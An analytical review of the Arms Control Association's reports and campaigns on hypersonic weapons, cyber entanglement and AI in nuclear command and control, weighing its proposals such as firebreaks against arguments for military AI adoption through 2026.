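The report's most important argument concerns entanglement, the sharing of sensors, communications or forces between nuclear and conventional missions. Klare takes the term from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment. The major powers use the same systems for both missions because one network is cheaper and more convenient than two. Klare uses this to explain how a war might become nuclear without anyone intending it.

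If NATO and Russian forces started fighting in the Baltic, each side would depend on its command network to track the enemy and direct its own forces, so each would have much to gain by disabling the other's network first. James Miller and Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, whom Klare quotes, think both sides would have "overwhelming incentives to go early" with cyberattacks. New weapons strengthen the incentive, because a commander who expects hypersonic missiles or drone swarms to hit radars and headquarters at the outset has less reason to wait.

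In one hypothetical conflict, NATO activates malware in Russia's military communications, intending only to hamper Russia's conventional forces, but some of the same links carry nuclear warnings and orders. Automation is likely to tie conventional and nuclear networks more closely together, and the added software gives intruders more places to break in. The Pentagon is building Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a system in which AI would sort data from many sensors and recommend which weapon to use. Admiral Chas Richard, who then led US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2022 that this system and nuclear command "have to be overlapped to a great extent".

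Russian officers then see parts of their nuclear network fail. They cannot tell whether the attacker meant to hit it, and a nuclear first strike might begin in much the same way. If they fear losing their missiles, they may put them on high alert or, in the worst case, launch them. An AI warning system could do harm here by misreading the situation, since nobody has real data on the approach of a nuclear attack to train it on. Leaders under pressure also tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which analysts call automation bias. If both sides automate, each system may treat the other's precautions as preparations to attack. Paul Scharre, also of the Center for a New American Security, calls the result a "flash war", after stock market crashes in which trading algorithms set each other off.

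Even if the malware never runs, a government that suspects its presence may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and then interpret an ambiguous warning in the worst way. The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy presented a cyberattack on American NC3 as possible grounds for a nuclear response. This threat may deter such attacks, but it makes an accidental one more dangerous.

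Klare's report gives a defender as little as five minutes to assess an attack, which it describes as the time a hypersonic glider needs to cover 2,000 miles. That would take a speed of 24,000 miles an hour, more than 30 times the speed of sound. But the report lists China's DF-17 at five to ten times the speed of sound, and even at the upper figure the flight would last at least a quarter of an hour. Ordinary intercontinental missiles are hypersonic too, as Klare says. Gliders cut the warning time largely because they fly lower and manoeuvre, so defenders detect them later.

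Each step in the argument is plausible, but the last is much weaker than the others. A government has a reason to launch on suspicion only if it thinks it would lose the ability to retaliate by waiting, and missile submarines at sea exist to prevent that. Klare responds that swarms of drones might track down submarines and mobile missiles, but he gives no estimate of when. The war in Ukraine is a poor test of the argument because, although Russia has used both cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles there, Ukraine has no nuclear forces that could become entangled.

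Klare's best historical case is the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet computer reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning and told his superiors it was an error. His decision supports keeping a human in the loop, but it is weaker support for the forecast that a confused government will launch, since the Soviet Union did not.

### The remedies, from unofficial talks to treaties

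Klare does not expect a single treaty to cover all these technologies. He proposes a series of steps, starting with those governments might accept now. Campaigners would educate officials and the public about the risks, while scientists and arms control experts from the United States, Russia and China would meet unofficially. Pugwash, an organisation that brings scientists together to discuss weapons, held such a meeting on hypersonic missiles in Geneva in December 2019. People with government ties could join the talks later.

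Governments could meanwhile act alone by separating their nuclear and conventional command links and requiring senior officials to approve any cyber operation that might cause escalation. The Trump administration had instead loosened American approval rules in 2018, letting commanders carry out some cyberattacks without asking the White House each time. President Biden reportedly kept that rule but sent large operations to the National Security Council for review.

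Official talks on strategic stability would follow, and then agreements, which would be non-binding at first. Klare's three priorities for binding agreements are that states not attack one another's nuclear command systems, not send swarms against one another's submarines and mobile missiles, and strictly limit automated systems that inform or initiate major battlefield decisions.

These priorities do not include a general ban on autonomous weapons, although ACA had earlier called for binding rules. The report treats a ban as one option alongside a political declaration, a code of conduct and national rules. By then Russia and the United States had blocked a binding agreement in the CCW, which works by consensus. Klare was probably being realistic, though campaigners could reply that a treaty without the main military powers might still stigmatise the weapons.

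A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command systems would address the cyber danger most directly, but inspections could not verify it. Acton argues that states could still enforce it, because each would scan its own networks and answer a violation in kind. This is not very reassuring, because answering in kind means interfering with the other side's nuclear command system, which the pledge is supposed to prevent. Separating the networks looks like the better remedy, because a state can do it alone, without having to trust others. But the state would have to give up the savings that led it to combine them, and Richard's testimony suggests that the Pentagon wanted more overlap.

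### "Arms Control Tomorrow", the project and the report

ACA used the name "Arms Control Tomorrow" for Klare's article series, for a later research project, and for the report that came out of that project. The project ran from March 2021 to December 2022 as part of a wider study of technology and nuclear decisions by the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. The network's *Nuclear and New Technologies* dates the start of the wider study to 2020. Germany's foreign ministry paid for it. Klare also thanks the network for its support, so his report and the project shared a name and some funding.

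Shannon Bugos, a senior policy analyst at ACA who had helped Klare with his report, wrote the project's own. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, which appeared that May, covers six technologies:

- hypersonic weapons
- cyberattacks on nuclear systems
- anti-satellite weapons
- military uses of AI
- drones
- lethal autonomous weapons

Bugos chose technologies that were already deployed or would be within about ten years, and that governments and civil society had begun to discuss. The second criterion makes the report more useful to diplomats, but it favours subjects that already have a forum over dangers that nobody has taken up. Klare had picked his four fields for their threat to strategic stability and human control and for how close they were to use in combat.

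The report draws on five online workshops, each with 12 to 20 former officials, policy experts and technical specialists. Bugos groups their concerns under four headings: a faster pace of conflict, greater uncertainty, a smaller human role and arms racing. She selected the risks that participants raised repeatedly and with great concern, which is a reasonable way to find out what experts worry about but doesn't measure how likely those risks are.

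Bugos is more even-handed than Klare. In her report, she accepts that the same technologies could improve early warning, help inspectors verify agreements and keep soldiers out of danger. She warns that people may distrust a machine when it is right as well as trust it when it is wrong. She also quotes General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, who saw no "game-changing effects" from Russia's first hypersonic strikes in Ukraine.

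Under the proposals, within five years governments could set up better hotlines, agree on definitions and norms, make unilateral promises and exchange information, for instance on which hypersonic missiles carry nuclear warheads. The United States could run its old and new nuclear command systems side by side until the new one proved reliable. Formal agreements might follow within ten years or later, and could include a successor to New START that covered long-range gliders.

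Bugos gives one example of a unilateral promise that spread, the United States' pledge in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Seven countries made the same pledge within months, and in December more than 150 states supported a UN resolution on the subject. But none of the seven had carried out such a test, and China, Russia and India, the three other countries that had, did not join the pledge. A test that fills an orbit with debris is also easy to see, while promises about algorithms or malware would be much harder to check. Detecting malware in a network reveals little about whether it was meant for spying or damage.

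### The case for competing

Klare says his report aims to "balance the scales", because Congress and the press had heard much more about the benefits of these technologies than about the risks. The report therefore argues for restraint and does not fully weigh the benefits against the risks.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House, argued the opposite in its 2021 final report. Klare quotes its warning that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. The commission wanted them ready by 2025 and expected well-tested autonomous weapons to bring "substantial military and even humanitarian benefit".

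To reduce the risk of escalation, the commission asked the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to discuss the dangers with Russia and China. It also proposed "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop machines from escalating a conflict without human intervention. Klare complains that the steps for reducing these risks fill four of the report's 756 pages. The more serious disagreement is over timing. The commission would adopt AI quickly and build in safeguards along the way, while Klare would slow adoption until governments understood the risks.

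Klare does not have a good answer for what happens if a rival refuses to slow down. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, raised this problem in remarks published with Sauer's article in 2016. Work said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

Anna Péczeli, a scholar of nuclear policy, argues for managing competition in these technologies instead of limiting their development. Her argument is strong for software, since companies and universities will go on improving AI whatever defence ministries agree. It also fits much of what ACA wants. Hotlines, separate command networks and human control over nuclear launch all govern how states use a technology without stopping anyone from developing it. But her approach conflicts with Klare's proposals to slow development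 itself, for example with a moratorium on hypersonic flight tests.

Later events have borne out Klare's forecast that commanders would come to rely on AI for battlefield decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technology* lists a report that the Pentagon used an AI program to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons to use against them. It also describes new rules that would emphasise human judgement over autonomous weapons while endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of the technology. These rules are closer to the commission's position than to Klare's.

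His diplomatic hopes have fared worse. He wanted the United States and Russia to resume their stability talks and negotiate a successor to New START, but the treaty expired without a replacement. In October 2022 the United States was among 70 countries calling for rules on autonomous weapons. It has since joined Russia in opposing two UN resolutions on the risks of military AI, which passed a General Assembly committee by large majorities, according to the Arms Control Association.

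The report's picture of AI is also dated. Klare mostly describes systems that recognise patterns, including one that repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle, and he says that machines cannot judge an enemy's moves in their political context. Language models can now take diplomatic reporting into account, but that does not settle whether a president should rely on their interpretation in a crisis. Automation bias may become a bigger problem as the advice improves, because leaders who have seen a system be right many times will be slower to doubt it.

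## The work on AI in nuclear command, 2024–2026

In November 2024, a week after the American presidential election, ACA published *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, which offered advice for the incoming administration. Klare wrote it with Xiaodon Liang, ACA's senior policy analyst. They asked what safeguards nuclear weapons need beyond a requirement that a person always approve their use, a question ACA has pursued ever since.

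The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a definition of "human in the loop" that the Pentagon adopted in 2012. A human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but need not approve its choices. For nuclear weapons, "human in the loop" usually means only that a person makes the final decision. In its 2022 policy review, the Biden administration went further and promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Taken literally, that covers the software that warns a president of an incoming attack. Klare and Liang complained that the nuclear powers had given little detail on how they would carry out such a promise.

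### Three dangers and four recommendations

The first danger Klare and Liang describe is the use of AI in entangled command systems, a subject Klare had covered before. Staff officers who plan a conventional strike should check whether it would also hit something the enemy needs for its nuclear forces. AI planning software might do this faster and weigh more factors. But if it is badly coded or trained on incomplete data, it could give that check too little weight and propose a strike on a nuclear command site. If the weapons are also autonomous, there may be no one to catch the mistake.

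The second danger is drones that can find mobile missiles. Klare's earlier report had warned about submarines as well, but he and Liang now expected mobile launchers to become vulnerable first, because the sensors needed to track submarines are still immature. Swarms of reconnaissance drones, with algorithms sorting radar, satellite and electronic data, could help an enemy follow launchers in real time. A country that relies on these launchers might respond by loading more warheads onto missiles it can fire on warning of an attack. If a drone accidentally damaged a launcher during a crisis, that could also look like the start of an attack.

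The third danger is bad data. Warning software must train on simulations because there are no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and it may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations (overfitting). An enemy could also tamper with the training data (data poisoning). Klare and Liang add that an enemy that did this might become overconfident, believing it had blinded the other side, and take risks in a crisis.

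They made four recommendations:

- Nuclear powers should separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. They call this a firebreak.
- The United States should preserve the layers of human oversight in its old NC3 as it replaces the equipment, and leave out unnecessary software.
- Nuclear powers should discuss the dangers with each other, officially and unofficially.
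- Governments should adopt binding rules that keep autonomous weapons under human oversight and make them shut down if they lose radio contact.

The firebreak is the best of these because, like separate nuclear and conventional networks, it needs no agreement with a rival. Major militaries seem least likely to accept the shutdown rule, since an enemy with a good jammer could switch the weapons off.

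Klare and Liang also wrongly stated that an American-led declaration on military AI recommends a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. An early draft did, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons, as Shanahan (2025) pointed out in an endnote to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The correction helps ACA's case, because governments had agreed to even less than Klare and Liang assumed.

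### Shanahan on AI outside the launch chain

Shanahan is an unusual ally for ACA. When he spoke against AI in nuclear command, Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) described the Pentagon centre he led as "leery of arms control". In his September 2025 article for *Arms Control Today*, he accepts that AI will spread through the armed forces and that much of this will be useful. He thinks a ban on automated launch is relatively easy to write, and he worries more about software that nobody thinks of as nuclear.

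A president's decision depends on far more than nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, and many other sensors, intelligence networks and conventional weapons feed into them or could. An error in one of these can pass to the next, and several AI models working together may behave in ways nobody predicted. Automation bias makes such errors harder to catch under stress. The people who receive the final information may not know that AI has shaped it.

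Shanahan considered language models a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests, because an analyst might use one for an ordinary assessment that is later used in nuclear planning. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study the effects of AI in conventional systems as well as nuclear ones. He called the models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for this work. Models have improved a great deal since, but disclosure would still be worthwhile because readers who know where a judgement came from can question its basis.

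### A false pattern on its way to a president

A hypothetical case shows how the two arguments fit together. Two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one fires a salvo of conventional missiles.

1. The other side's warning algorithm has trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It finds a similar pattern in the salvo and classifies it as the start of a nuclear strike.
2. An intelligence program takes in that result and flags ordinary truck movements at an enemy missile base as preparations for a second wave.
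3. A language model drafts a summary that lists the salvo and the trucks as two separate signs of attack.
4. The warning and the summary enter the nuclear command system, where planning software turns them into a menu of responses.
5. The president receives the menu with a few minutes to choose.

A human is in the loop throughout, because nothing happens until the president decides. The firebreak would be an officer between steps 3 and 4, who would have to read the warning and decide whether to pass it on. The officer could check the warning against radar, ask why an enemy would begin a nuclear war with so few missiles, and stop the warning there, much as Petrov did in 1983.

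But the officer would also see two signs of attack when there is only one. Unless someone has recorded that the second depends on the first, the human check may confirm the machine's error. To work well, separation therefore needs both Shanahan's disclosure rule and time, and a government that plans to launch before enemy warheads land has very little time.

### The Firebreaks project

ACA's current research project is named after this kind of barrier. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* describes the project as a joint effort with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in California and the European Leadership Network, ACA's partner in its earlier study of technology. Carnegie's 2025 project grant pays for the work, and Liang coordinates it.

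The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* says that researchers have described the dangers of AI in nuclear operations at length, but that their recommendations have been "tentative and scattershot". It sets out a plan in which the partners will first bring together specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations to draw up a menu of specific safeguards. They will then test these in the American context, partly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis to see how a proposed safeguard would hold up. Finally, experts on other nuclear powers will consider whether the same measures could work in those countries. The European Leadership Network's main job is to find those experts.

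This is a sensible design, and the complaint applies to some of ACA's own earlier work. An exercise can show that a safeguard is too slow or that officers would find ways around it, but it is much less able to show that one is safe. Shanahan wrote in his article that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient, because no simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. Outsiders running an exercise also have to guess at classified procedures.

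### Kimball's campaign in 2026

Kimball took the subject to a much larger audience on 14 July 2026, at an assembly of Nobel laureates in Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome. More than 200 people attended, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026).

In his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) called keeping a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient". He asked nuclear-armed states to keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, and to rule out using AI to choose targets in nuclear war plans or new targets once a nuclear war had begun. He also asked them to report regularly on their use of AI to a standing group of government experts, and to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation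 so that leaders would have more time.

Two days later the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly issued its *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Every government believes its own integration is careful, so a treaty in those words would prohibit very little. Kimball's separate requests are more useful because it would be clear if a government refused them. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, thought the declaration's value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules.

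In August ACA asked its supporters for money to expand this work. ACA's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls keeping a human in the loop "woefully insufficient", which is a little stronger than Kimball's wording in July. Kimball's September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), adds independent audits to the list of requests but leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting. It asks Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping to open talks on the subject at their summit in Washington that month.

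On 11 September ACA held a public event at the National Press Club. In his speech there, *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) said that progress in AI over the past year had worsened the risks he described in 2025. He said AI now increasingly takes actions "on our behalf", as well as shaping what commanders believe. Herbert Lin of Stanford, Matthew Sharp of MIT and Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations then discussed remedies, according to ACA's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*.

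The November issue of the journal carried two features on the subject. The first, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. The second has the same title as Shanahan's speech and is probably based on it.

### Whether militaries are racing to adopt it

ACA's publications differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command. In 2024 Klare and Liang wrote that the United States, Russia and China were installing AI decision aids in their nuclear command systems. A year later Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence that any nuclear state" intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or into formal decision procedures. In September 2026 Kimball described all three militaries as "racing to integrate AI tools" into nuclear command.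 Yet ACA's fact sheet on keeping a human in the loop, reviewed that July, says only that armed forces are integrating AI into all their operations, "including potentially" NC3.

The difference is partly one of definition. Shanahan was writing about AI inside NC3 itself, and in the same passage he called its spread into neighbouring systems almost certain. Kimball's "AI tools" could include anything that helps a nuclear commander sort information.

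American practice has also changed. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command "will use" AI to speed up decisions, with humans keeping authority. Shanahan quotes this testimony, so his claim of "no evidence" was probably too strong even when he wrote it. In March 2026 Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told a House committee that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, as Kimball noted in his July speech. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group, also describes integration as under way. The group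 wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for faults that AI might introduce.

Still, Correll was describing the analysis of large streams of data across a whole command, not the equipment that carries a launch order. When Kimball gave evidence of integration in July, he quoted only American sources. "Racing" fairly describes how the United States is adopting AI around its nuclear forces, but Kimball has not shown that Russia and China are doing the same.

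The editorial's claim about India is weaker. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could attack nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, then writes, without giving a source, that India "launched such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan. He could mean that India hit nuclear-related sites, that it used autonomous weapons, that AI chose the targets, or all of these. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistani territory. That supports the general worry about conventional wars between nuclear powers, but it is a much smaller claim than Kimball's. Better evidence is needed before the episode can be cited as an AI-directed attack on nuclear infrastructure.

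### The case for using AI

Strategic Command argues that a commander who understands a situation sooner can make a better decision. In remarks Kimball quotes, its head said in October 2024 that AI would provide "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence. Air Force officers say much the same in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. They want thorough testing first and insist that the president will always decide.

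In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, Lin (2025) sees real benefits in using AI for planning and for predicting when equipment will need maintenance. He would put avoiding catastrophe first and keep human judgement in critical decisions. His position is close to Shanahan's, and ACA invited Lin to its September event. Even Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thinks AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information. She points out that these systems are already partly automated.

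Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would go further. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines a war in which American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model of Chinese decision-making might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several. Peters argues that if such models predict better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

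The argument depends largely on that "if". No country has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so nobody can check whether an estimate of 2% should have been 20%. Peters himself calls such situations "largely unprecedented". Frightened decision-makers may also give a precise figure more weight than an adviser's stated uncertainty, which is how automation bias causes harm.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes the best argument for AI. A president who hears that missiles are on their way may have only a few minutes to respond. In that time, a decision aid could compare the military effects and civilian deaths of different options more carefully than a president can now. The present system does not provide the calm human deliberation that critics tend to compare AI with. Kimball would instead drop plans for prompt retaliation, which would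 remove the short deadline. His remedy does not depend on the software being right, but it would require the Pentagon to change a nuclear posture it has defended for decades.

A different objection is that campaigners worry about something governments would never do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, now or in the future. But it also argues that AI will make nuclear war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. This supports ACA's move beyond "human in the loop". If governments were always going to keep the final decision, they give up nothing by promising to keep it, and the promise changes little.

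### What governments have agreed to

The promise is the one part of ACA's programme that governments have largely accepted. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". War on the Rocks (2026) calls this and later steps modest progress. ACA's fact sheet collects statements from the other three nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) and from India and Pakistan. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, including the broader wording about "informing" the president's decisions.

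The statements vary. Biden and Xi's covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress's defence act for 2025 states as policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's orders, but it doesn't list forbidden uses. Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the law does not define it. The Rome Declaration uses that phrase in calling for a treaty.

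Governments have done much less to put the principle into practice. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear powers to publish policies keeping AI-assisted command systems under human oversight and asks them to affirm that such systems will not start a nuclear decision on their own. Kimball based his request for regular reports on this text. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a country could satisfy this one with a published policy without revealing what software it uses.

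The NPT review conference in spring 2026, an obvious place to go further, was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) says the conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons at all. Some countries mentioned human control in their national reports, but as late as September, ACA knew of no talks between nuclear powers on how to carry out the principle.

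Kimball then got part of what his editorial had asked for. After the Washington summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America (2026) in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement did, but it still lets each country decide what counts as being involved.

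Perry World House sees more room for agreement on AI in nuclear systems than on most other nuclear questions, and is starting a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. The new dialogue provides a forum for those proposals. A rule separating warning systems from launch authority would be a good first test, because it requires neither country to give up a weapon. Verification would be difficult, since neither is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command network, but each would be safer keeping its own systems separate even if the other cheated.
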